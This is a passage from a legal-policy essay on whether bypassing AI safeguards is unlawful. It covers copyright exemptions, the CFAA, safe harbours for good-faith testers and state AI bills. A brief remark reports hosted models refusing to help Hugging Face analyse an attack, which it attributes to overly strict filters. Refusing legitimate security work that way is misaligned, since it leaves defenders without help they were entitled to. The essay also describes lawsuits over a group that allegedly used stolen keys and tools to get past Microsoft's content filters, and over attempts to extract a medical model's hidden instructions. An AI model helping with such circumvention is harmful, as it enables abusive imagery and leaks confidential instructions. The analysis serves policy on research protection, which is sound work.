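The final rule came out on 25 October 2024 without the AI exemption, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter had stressed that the refusal did not reflect on the value of the research. She also said an exemption might do harm by suggesting that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. A journalist or hobbyist who tested a chatbot for bias might not count as a good-faith researcher, and would be worse off if people thought such testing needed an exemption.

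Researchers were left with a favourable interpretation from the government's copyright experts. In some ways this is better than what they had asked for.

| Risk to the researcher | With the exemption | With only the Register's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A section 1201 claim for bypassing a safeguard | Protected until October 2027 if the research met the conditions | A court could follow the reading or reject it |
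| A section 1201 claim for supplying test software | Not protected, because exemptions do not cover tools | If the safeguard is not an access control, the software is probably not an illegal tool for breaking one |
| A claim for breach of the terms of service | Not protected | Not protected |
| Suspension of the account | Not protected | Not protected |

Courts may not follow this reading, because they interpret section 1201 for themselves. In July 2026, for example, a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 claim against a company for copying its search results automatically, although Google may file it again, Techdirt reported. The case involved no exemption, and the outcome depended on what the judge thought the statute covered. Some AI companies have since disagreed with the Register about safeguards in their own lawsuits. If a court agreed with them, a researcher would have no exemption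 to rely on. She could not count on fair use either, because section 1201, like the Canadian ban, does not mention infringement as a condition.

Perlmutter also qualified nearly every finding by saying it rested on the evidence before her. Research that involved breaking into a login system, or obtaining a model's parameters from its provider's servers, would be a different case.

Better evidence might not win an exemption next time. Perlmutter said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for use on other people's servers. Past exemptions dealt with devices and copies that people had acquired lawfully. Every answer from a large model costs the provider money, and she thought heavy testing without permission might affect the provider's ability to offer free or cheap services. That concern is sensible for large automated tests, but much bias research needs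 only as many answers as a busy customer might request.

She also declined to adopt NTIA's fallback suggestion to read the existing security research exemption as covering some trustworthiness research. Nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the proper process, and it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission.

The supporters' best evidence in a future review would be a court decision that a safeguard is an access control, because it would answer the objection that section 1201 does not apply. But someone would have to lose a lawsuit to produce that decision, and a later exemption would come too late for that person.

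The Register's interpretation also applies regardless of motive. If jailbreaking a chatbot to study bias is not circumvention, then neither is jailbreaking it for help with a crime. An American legislator who wanted to deter malicious jailbreaking could not rely on section 1201 as the Register reads it, and would need new legislation.

### The cycle that ends in 2027

Perlmutter invited the supporters to try again in the next review, which is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* lists the timetable. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office published a notice sorting the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Existing exemptions that the Librarian renews will run from October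 2027 to October 2030.

It is not certain whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, mentions six of them, including one for captioning, one for disc playback, one for smart televisions, two for video games and one for repair. None of these would cover tests of AI models, but the newsletter does not name the other four. The deadline for petitions has passed, so if the request is not among those four, a new exemption for AI research could not take effect before October 2030 on the usual timetable.

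According to Gayed, the Office confirmed in the notice that the exemption for text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks to compile training data for AI models. Within that exemption's limits, a university team can therefore break the locks on e-books to build its own model, but it has no equivalent exemption for testing a company's model. The Office also intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research.

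The Office renews exemptions easily when nobody objects. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), Weinberg describes asking it to renew an exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. No one opposed the request, and the Office announced in October that it intended to renew the exemption. The exemption for medical device repair is the only existing one that the Office will not renew in this way. Manufacturers challenged it in court and lost on 1 September 2026, but they and several entertainment trade associations then opposed its renewal, so its supporters have to make their case again. An exemption for testing AI models would probably face similar opposition if providers disliked the results.

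AI also changes a lot in the three years between reviews. The 2024 recommendation discussed studies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, which newer models have long since replaced. NTIA had already concluded that the review might no longer be suited to balancing the interests of copyright owners and lawful users, partly because it responds slowly to new technology.

The official who grants exemptions may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, H.R. 6028, that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and transfer several powers to the Register, who would become a presidential appointee, according to Techdirt. If the bill becomes law and those powers include granting exemptions, the Register, who now only recommends them, would also grant them.

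## Lawsuits over bypassed AI safeguards

Within about four months of the refusal to exempt AI research, two companies had filed suits that treated bypassing AI safeguards as circumvention. Microsoft sued a group it accused of selling access to its AI service and ways to bypass the safeguards. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI system, sued a competitor for trying to extract the system's hidden instructions. Both suits relied on section 1201 and several other laws. Neither appears to have produced a ruling on whether bypassing an AI safeguard is unlawful in itself.

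### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform. A customer's software connects with an API key, which works like a password. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make images that its rules forbid. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. Two months later, it named four of them, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

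Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), some members stole keys from several customers, built software that used those keys to send requests to Azure, and sold access to it. The software also helped users find ways past Microsoft's content filters. The group allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

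Three of the users gained access through the same software but, as far as Microsoft could tell, made nothing that broke its terms. Microsoft still sued them on four of its seven grounds.

| Legal ground | What the defendants allegedly did | Used against the three who made nothing disallowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entered Azure's computers without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Yes |
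| Section 1201, breaking an access control | Used stolen keys to reach copyrighted software, and got round the content filters | Yes |
| Section 1201, tools and services | Supplied the means of doing this | No |
| Trademark law | Spread images whose embedded data named Microsoft as the source | No |
| Racketeering law | Ran a joint fraud with stolen keys | No |
| Trespass | Used Microsoft's computers without permission | Yes |
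| Interference with contracts | Drained the accounts of Microsoft's customers | Yes |

This case rested mainly on the stolen keys. Every claim repeats the background facts, which include the filters, but only the first section 1201 claim then mentions the filters specifically. In that claim, Microsoft argues that Azure's software is a copyrighted work and that the key system controls access to it. It adds, in a single sentence, that the defendants bypassed the filters and so reached parts of the software otherwise closed to them. Microsoft does not identify those parts, but it may mean the image generator, which a blocked request never reaches. The Register's reasoning about filters would count against that argument.

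Even the stolen keys may not support a section 1201 claim under most federal trial courts' treatment of valid credentials, because a stolen key remains valid until someone cancels it. Microsoft could reply that the defendants also manipulated other identifying information in their requests. Its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim avoids this problem because it depends on whether the defendants had permission to enter, not on whether they bypassed a digital lock.

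For each of the two section 1201 claims, Microsoft asked for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act, for at least 2,500 acts, as an alternative to its actual losses:

- at the minimum, 2,500 acts × $200 = $500,000;
- at the maximum, 2,500 acts × $2,500 = $6,250,000.

American law sets damages per act of circumvention, whereas the Canadian court in the Nintendo case set them per copyrighted work. The American method could be much harsher for AI safeguards, because researchers who test a model often send it thousands of messages. If a court treated each jailbreaking message as a separate act, damages for a study that used 10,000 of them would be at least $2 million. Under the Canadian method, damages for the same study of one copyrighted program would be at most $20,000.

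The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the group used, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). He did so before the court papers became public, so he had presumably heard only Microsoft's side. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that the court granted a preliminary injunction and that the company was preparing to refer members of the group to police in several countries. Microsoft had already dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's running list of such operations, the entry on the group reports the seizure of domains but no judgment.

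### OpenEvidence and the hidden instructions

The second suit has more to do with safeguards. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, answers doctors' questions from current medical research and offers its full version only to licensed medical professionals. On 26 February 2025, it filed its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against a Montreal competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. Mullie allegedly registered by posing as a medical professional in Florida and using that person's identification number. The defendants then allegedly sent dozens of messages designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions. OpenEvidence says Pathway used the system again after receiving a demand to stop.

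OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract and under trade secrets law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201, trademark law and a Massachusetts law on deceptive trade practices. The trade secrets claim attracted the most interest from lawyers and law professors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, ask what still meets that test if any user with a login can get a company's information by asking a model for it.

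The false registration helps OpenEvidence with this difficulty. The statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. If a real doctor had sent the same messages from her own account, she could have argued that she was only studying a product she was entitled to use. OpenEvidence would then have had to show that the questions themselves were improper.

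The complaint acknowledges that AI companies commonly test each other's products, which it compares to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. It compares Pathway's conduct to sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe. This second comparison fits the false registration quite well but fits the messages less well, because a user whose messages succeed receives the instructions in an ordinary answer from the service.

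According to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, Pathway replied that it had obtained nothing, that the instructions were still confidential and that it had only been doing normal competitive testing. OpenEvidence itself had said it was unclear how much Pathway had obtained. If Pathway obtained nothing, a claim for damages would be hard to sustain, although a court can also forbid a threatened theft of trade secrets.

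No court decided any of this. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity, a company it was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. It dropped the suit without prejudice, so it can sue again, and it planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss that case as an attempt to use the courts to stifle competition (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*).

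### Rulings on automated requests

No court appears to have ruled on whether a message to an AI model can circumvent an access control. The closest decisions concern programs that collect web pages automatically. In December 2025, Judge Stein in New York ruled on publishers' claims that OpenAI had ignored their robots.txt files. According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025), he held that collecting pages in breach of such a file does not violate section 1201. The file is only a request, so there was nothing to circumvent. By the same reasoning, a usage policy that forbids certain messages is not an access control. A filter is different because it blocks some messages.

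Two rulings in 2026 dealt with a system that blocks visitors. Google uses SearchGuard to block automated programs from its search results, and SerpApi sells a tool that collects those results anyway. On 20 July a California judge dismissed all of Google's claims against SerpApi, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She held that where the results contain no copyrighted content, SearchGuard does not control access in the statute's sense. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* explains that Google could try again only for copyrighted parts of the results, such as licensed images, and had to allege that their owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them. Google amended its complaint, and SerpApi (2026) asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, with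 a hearing set for 29 September.

Reddit did better in New York against SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard did not control access to the posts, because any human visitor could read them. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for anyone else. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that most of Reddit's section 1201 claims can go ahead, against SerpApi for supplying the tool and against Perplexity for using it. The judge ruled only on whether the claims were plausible, before any evidence was presented.

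The door comparison could help AI companies, because an input filter also lets some requests through and stops others. A person who disguises a forbidden request does roughly what SerpApi allegedly did when it made automated requests look human. But Reddit's complaint satisfied the judge that copyrighted posts lay behind the door, and Google lost where it could point to no copyrighted work. The dangerous advice that a filter stops a chatbot from giving does not exist until the model produces it, so it is not a work that the provider wrote and locked away. Microsoft's theory avoids this problem by treating the software as the protected work, but Microsoft then has to explain how a customer already using the software lacks access to it.

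Hidden instructions are the exception, because they exist before anyone uses the system and may well be long and original enough for copyright to protect them. So the reasoning in the Reddit case would help OpenEvidence more than it would help a provider suing over biased or offensive answers.

The New York judge also did not decide whether section 1201 requires a link to infringement, because Reddit's claims would meet that requirement anyway. Federal appeals courts disagree on the question, which matters to researchers because, if a link is required, a researcher whose testing is fair use has a good defence even if a court treats the safeguard as an access control.

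### Account holders and computer misuse law

Storm-2139 allegedly used other people's keys, and Mullie allegedly used another person's identity. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot, however, use their own accounts and break only the provider's terms.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. The test is whether the user is entitled to access that part of the computer, which the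 Court described as whether the "gates" are up or down. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract can too.

After *Van Buren*, an account holder who jailbreaks a model seems fairly safe from liability under this statute. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says it is a stretch to call such prompting hacking, since the user doesn't break through a code barrier or fake a password. It takes the same view of people who retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already given them the whole model. Hidden instructions are again a harder case, since a provider could describe them as an area of the computer closed to users.

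*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out a further risk from the part of the statute that forbids damaging a computer without authorisation. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Jailbreaking a model does not alter it, so this part probably does not cover ordinary testing, but it could cover a test that crashed the service. A provider can also withdraw its permission. In a 2016 case brought by Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using the site after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban therefore takes a greater risk than one who only breaks the terms.

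Canada's law depends more on whether the person acted honestly. Section 342.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison, to obtain a computer service "fraudulently and without colour of right". A person has colour of right if she honestly believes in facts or a legal entitlement that would justify what she did. A researcher who pays for an account in her own name can say that she deceived nobody and thought she was entitled to use it. Someone who registered with a doctor's identification number would have difficulty saying the same. But the Supreme Court of Canada has made no ruling like *Van Buren*, and prosecutors have used the section against police officers who searched databases for private reasons. An account holder who knows that the terms forbid jailbreaking therefore faces somewhat more legal risk in Canada than in the United States. Section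 342.2 also bans programs designed primarily for committing the offence, if the person knows of that use.

Dishonesty is an awkward legal test for this research, because testers often tell a model false things. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) lists people who probe AI safeguards among the researchers who might do this. Typing a made-up story into a chatbot seems much less like fraud than putting a false name on a registration form, since no person relies on the story and the account holder has paid for the answer. A court would probably recognize the difference, but a university's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

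Neither country appears to have a reported prosecution for jailbreaking alone. In the United States, a security researcher is unlikely to be prosecuted for it, partly because federal prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith research under this statute.

### Terms of service

Contract law is the only one of these grounds that clearly covers an account holder who bypasses a safeguard and does nothing else wrong. Microsoft's complaint quotes its customer agreement, which bars customers from acting to "work around any technical limitations" in a product. On a plain reading, a customer who jailbroke an Azure model to study bias would breach this term unless Microsoft had given permission. Permission is possible, since Microsoft lets some approved customers change the content filters. Canadian courts would probably enforce a term this clear. In the Blacklock's case, Justice Roy held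 Parks Canada to terms that its officer had not read, and sided with the agency on those terms only because they were ambiguous.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Microsoft describes its terms at length but does not sue anyone for breaching them, presumably because the people with stolen keys had never accepted them. A provider must usually prove a loss to recover substantial damages, and a few hundred answers cost it very little. Closing an account is quicker and cheaper than suing, which is probably why researchers complain about suspensions rather than contract lawsuits.

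A ban on bypassing safeguards would therefore change little for thieves and impostors, whom existing law already covers. It would mainly affect people who use their own accounts, by replacing a weak contract claim with a fine or with damages awarded without proof of loss. Some of those people want help with a crime. Other criminal laws may apply once they act on the answer or begin to attempt the crime, and a ban would let the authorities step in sooner. But at that stage, someone planning a crime and someone testing a safeguard may have sent the same messages.

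## Legal permission for good-faith testing

A tester and a criminal may send the same messages to a model, so the law needs another way to tell them apart. Security researchers had this problem long before chatbots, because looking for a flaw in somebody's computer system resembles preparing to exploit it. In *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for these researchers, asks how governments can support them without giving attackers a defence. Some existing permissions depend on the researcher's purpose, while others require her to get approval in advance.

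| Permission | Who qualifies | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| United States exemption for security research | Anyone testing a device she lawfully acquired, or a system whose owner or operator agrees | The Librarian of Congress, by not renewing it every three years |
| US Justice Department charging policy | Anyone doing good-faith security research | The department, at any time |
| Portugal's cybercrime law | Anyone who meets the conditions in the law | Lawmakers |
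| Britain's plan for authorised AI testing | AI developers and child protection bodies that ministers approve | Ministers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluators whom a participating company accepts | The company, by leaving the code |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone testing an adopting company's own AI systems in good faith | The company, but only for future research |

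### The security research exemption

American researchers have had an exemption from section 1201 for good-faith security research since 2015. The first version, quoted in Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015), let a person break a lock on the software in a "lawfully acquired device or machine". The research had to take place in a controlled environment and could not violate any other applicable law. A researcher who broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act therefore lost the exemption and also violated section 1201. Canada's exception for encryption research still has a similar condition.

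In 2018 the Librarian of Congress relaxed both conditions. The Librarian removed the word "controlled" because it was ambiguous, and allowed researchers to test systems in live use as long as they avoided harm. Rapid7 (2018) pointed out that shutting off a car's engine on a highway would still be forbidden. The new wording also covered computers and networks whose owner or operator agreed to the test. According to TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a university law clinic had sought changes on behalf of two computer scientists, Ed Felten and Alex Halderman.

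In 2021 the Librarian of Congress stopped requiring researchers to obey every other law to qualify for the exemption. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) describes many calls for a clearer exemption, made by people who were unsure which activities it covered. The current text states that researchers may still be liable under other laws, but breaking one no longer disqualifies them from the exemption.

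Hobbyists can use the exemption, because it does not require a university post or a licence. It also does not require a researcher to get the company's approval before she publishes, but she must use what she learns primarily to make such products or their users safer. Sharing her software is riskier, because the tool ban still applies. Luis Zambrano Ramos, an NTIA official, notes in *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World* (2024) that it is unclear how far other people may help someone who has an exemption. For example, a researcher who can publish a description of a flaw in a voting machine may not know whether she can give a colleague the program that unlocked the machine.

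Voting machines are a real example. Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, two computer scientists who helped win the original exemption, asked for its renewal in August 2026. In their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, they said that copyright holders had threatened one of them with litigation in the previous three years over research on voting software. They also knew of software makers who had threatened journalists for reporting on security research. They named no companies, but this is the kind of first-hand evidence that supporters of the AI exemption lacked in 2024. Their account also shows that an exemption does not stop companies from making threats, though it gives the researcher's lawyer a good reply.

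AI researchers can use the exemption only if they are looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a study of discrimination may not qualify. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law list other faults that may fall outside the existing protections, including inaccurate or toxic answers, copyright infringement and sexual images of real people. They add that companies' policies on reporting flaws usually have the same gap. IBM (2025), for instance, promises to protect good-faith research but defines it as the study of security flaws.

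The boundary is especially hard to apply to jailbreaking. A researcher who reports that a filter can be bypassed may have found a vulnerability, but one who bypasses the same filter to count how many of the answers it was blocking are racist may only have found bias. If the model is hosted, even the security researcher needs the operator's agreement.

This gap does limited harm now, because the Copyright Office doubts that ordinary jailbreaking violates section 1201. It would matter much more under a law that banned bypassing AI safeguards and borrowed its research exception from security law, because that exception would not protect people who study bias.

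### The Justice Department's policy on prosecutions

Security researchers face legal risks beyond those of breaking a digital lock. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines that research in almost the same words as the exemption. Both the researcher's conduct and her intentions must fit the definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it would not qualify.

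The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived the press release, but disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) quoted the policy as current in August 2026. It also quoted the policy's statement that nobody can rely on it to create an enforceable right. A defendant therefore can't ask a judge to dismiss charges on the ground that a prosecutor ignored the policy. State prosecutors can disregard it, companies can still sue, and a new attorney general could replace it without Congress's approval.

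HackerOne has asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Geiger and Chopra reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. But in January 2026 Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy still "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

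The uncertainty is probably tolerable for most people who jailbreak a chatbot from their own account, because the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the Act in *Van Buren* already makes a charge unlikely. The policy would matter more to a researcher who kept testing after the provider had told her in writing to stop, but it leaves unclear whether prosecutors would regard a study of bias as security research.

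### Portugal's immunity and Britain's authorised testers

Portugal has put its protection into a statute. Decree-Law 125/2025, issued in December 2025 to carry out an EU directive on cybersecurity, added an article to the country's cybercrime law. Under the article, a researcher who enters a system or intercepts data without permission is not punishable if she meets a list of conditions. The main ones are that she must:

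- look only for vulnerabilities that she did not create, in order to improve security by disclosing them;
- do no more than is necessary to find them, without disrupting the service or altering data;
- avoid certain techniques, including phishing and stealing passwords;
- seek no financial gain beyond her normal professional pay;
- report what she finds immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre;
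- keep any data she obtains confidential, and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

This is much better for her than the American policy, because a court has to apply it whatever the prosecutor thinks. It doesn't require the owner's consent, so it is more useful to independent researchers than Canada's security testing exception. A court can also check most of the conditions afterwards, such as whether she reported the flaw and deleted the data, so it doesn't have to rely only on her account of her motives.

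But the Portuguese law has the same gap as the American exemption. A researcher could probably call it a vulnerability if she got a chatbot to reveal confidential records, but probably not if she showed that it insulted immigrants. The article also covers only criminal liability, so she would still be bound by any contract.

Britain has taken a different approach to tests that may themselves be crimes. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime there, even with an AI model, so a tester who checks whether a model will produce such images may commit a serious offence if it does. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these checks. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's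 consent. Testers have no protection until the provision is in force and ministers have authorised their organisation.

Approval in advance makes sense here because the output is illegal to possess and could harm real children if it leaked, and very few people need to run the test. An exception based on good faith would also give anyone caught with such images an obvious excuse. These reasons are weaker for most tests of safeguards, which usually produce offensive or inaccurate text. If every study of bias needed a minister's approval, a government could block researchers it found inconvenient.

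The amendment permitted testing but did not require companies to submit to it. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory. Removing a criminal penalty does not by itself give outsiders access to a company's model.

### What companies promise

Permission to test a hosted model therefore comes mostly from the company that runs it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service, and the way they enforced them, were discouraging good-faith research. They asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing.

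Companies allowed some outside testing at the time, but they chose the testers. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said this left out people without elite connections, who feared losing their accounts. Some also worried about their chances of working for those companies later. Almost a year after the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

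HackerOne produced a standard version of the legal promise in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technological protections. The company also agrees to relax its terms of service to a limited extent and to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised research (HackerOne, 2026). Unlike the American exemption, the promise covers unwanted model behaviour as well as security flaws.

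The scheme's rules are fairly protective of researchers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a company cannot withdraw the promise from research it already covers, and should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they are supposed to look to common practice in the field. But each company chooses whether to join. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, while companies must opt in to the AI version. The promise also applies only to research that reaches the company while its programme is active, according to HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

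The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Canada's definition of breaking an access control both depend on permission, so a company can make otherwise illegal conduct lawful by promising to treat it as authorised. If a ban on bypassing AI safeguards worked the same way, it would protect researchers only when they tested models from companies that had made that promise. If the ban ignored permission, a prosecutor could charge a researcher whom the company had invited to test its model.

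A company can also give permission only for systems it owns or controls. If an airline's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the airline can allow tests of its own filters and hidden instructions, but it can't waive OpenAI's rights. GitHub handles a similar problem in its rewards programme for people who report security flaws. Before it shares details of a report with another affected company, it gets that company's commitment not to sue, and it identifies the researcher only with her written permission.

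The largest AI companies have kept more control over outside research, as Johnson reported in January 2026. OpenAI selects members of its red teaming network through applications and decides which tests to commission from them. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers apply separately to study safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy is open to people it has not selected, but it covers testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic asks testers to do no more than they need to prove that one exists. Researchers must notify the company before publishing, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

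These programmes are useful to people whose work fits them, but they are a poor basis for a study that ranks several companies' models by how often they give racist answers. The author would need permission from every company, including those the results could embarrass, or would have to leave some out.

### Why a safe harbour does not keep an account open

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue, so it does not stop the company from closing a researcher's account. The terms of service usually allow this, and the company's software may suspend a user automatically after a run of suspicious messages. Tim Boucher, a researcher who tests generative AI, told the Copyright Office in 2024 that a service had banned him over this kind of work.

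In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen writes that banned researchers sometimes open new accounts to continue their work. The Copyright Office did not regard that as circumvention, but the company can close the new account as well. HackerOne's announcement does not mention keeping accounts open. Relaxing the terms of service removes one reason for a suspension, but a company may have others.

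The technical safe harbour was meant to fill this gap, but it is harder to provide than a promise not to sue. A company can decide not to sue after learning who the user was and what she was doing. To avoid suspending her, it has to recognise her as a researcher while her messages still look like an attack, and anyone seeking dangerous information would have an incentive to claim to be one.

Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. They also suggested a fair appeal process for people whose accounts had been suspended. Vetting works better for a long study, because a suspension halfway through can ruin the results even if the appeal succeeds. An appeal is better for a journalist or hobbyist with no institution to vouch for them.

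The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains something close to a technical safe harbour. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A company's disclosure procedure cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

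An evaluator who has a version with few safeguards may not need to jailbreak anything to learn what the model can do, but she would still have to test the public version to find out whether its safeguards hold. The code's main weakness is that it protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted, under criteria the company publishes. It also focuses on dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a researcher studying everyday discrimination would struggle to use it.

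### State AI bills that overlook authorisation

A law can also make testing harder without forbidding it. In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten bills from seven American states that regulate large developers of the most advanced models. Four had become law. None makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. The bills mostly require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and several count a cyberattack as one, though they define that risk differently.

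| Bill or law | The cyberattack a developer must plan for | Does it include an authorised test? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 | One carried out or "assisted by" a model | Yes, because the wording ignores authorisation |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315), and a Massachusetts Senate bill | One that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Not if a person directs the test, but possibly if an AI agent runs it alone |
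| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The same, but "cyberattack" means access without authorisation or beyond it | No |

A hospital might hire a tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and she might use an AI model to sort the results. Under the Michigan wording, her work resembles the risk that the developer has to guard against, even though the hospital asked for it. The bill doesn't count evaluating a model as deploying it, but that helps a developer testing its own model, not a tester using the model to check a hospital's network.

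These bills concern disasters, and no hospital test comes near their thresholds. Michigan's is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and California's differs mainly in requiring more than 50 casualties. But disclose.io argues that the bills would still affect such tests, because developers will restrict the abilities that could lead to a disaster, and their filters can't detect whether a particular user has permission. It quotes a 2025 draft from the US standards agency NIST, which accepts that security research and misuse may be hard to tell apart without more context.

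This is plausible, but disclose.io calls it an inference and gives no example of a developer that tightened a filter because of a state law. Hosted models had already refused to help Hugging Face's team analyse an attack in July 2026, before most of these laws applied. The better argument is that such laws give companies a reason not to loosen filters that are already too strict. A company's lawyers may fear an auditor's questions about an attack the company's model allowed more than complaints from defenders whose requests it refused.

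Protecting good-faith testing need not weaken the bills. Besides Connecticut's definition, disclose.io recommends a sentence saying that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. This would not force a company to help anyone, but it would give the company's lawyers something to cite when they approved a more permissive filter. disclose.io also wants companies to publish what they mean by a "vetted" researcher, so that people without an institution can qualify.

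Connecticut's definition would be less useful in a ban on bypassing safeguards, because the authorisation it refers to concerns the system under attack. The hospital can allow its tester to break into its network, but if the model refused to help her, she would need the provider's permission to get round the refusal. A researcher who wanted to test the model itself would need that permission from the start, and the provider might have good commercial reasons to refuse it.

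## Where locks and AI safeguards are alike and where they differ

Researchers would need an exception for good-faith testing only if bypassing a safeguard were illegal. No country appears to have passed or proposed a general ban on it. Vietnam and China have banned related kinds of tampering, and some members of the United States Congress want to punish foreign companies that bypass AI companies' controls to copy their models. There is still a serious case for a general ban. Whether Canada's digital-lock law could serve as a model for that ban depends on how closely an AI safeguard resembles a digital lock.

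### The case for a ban

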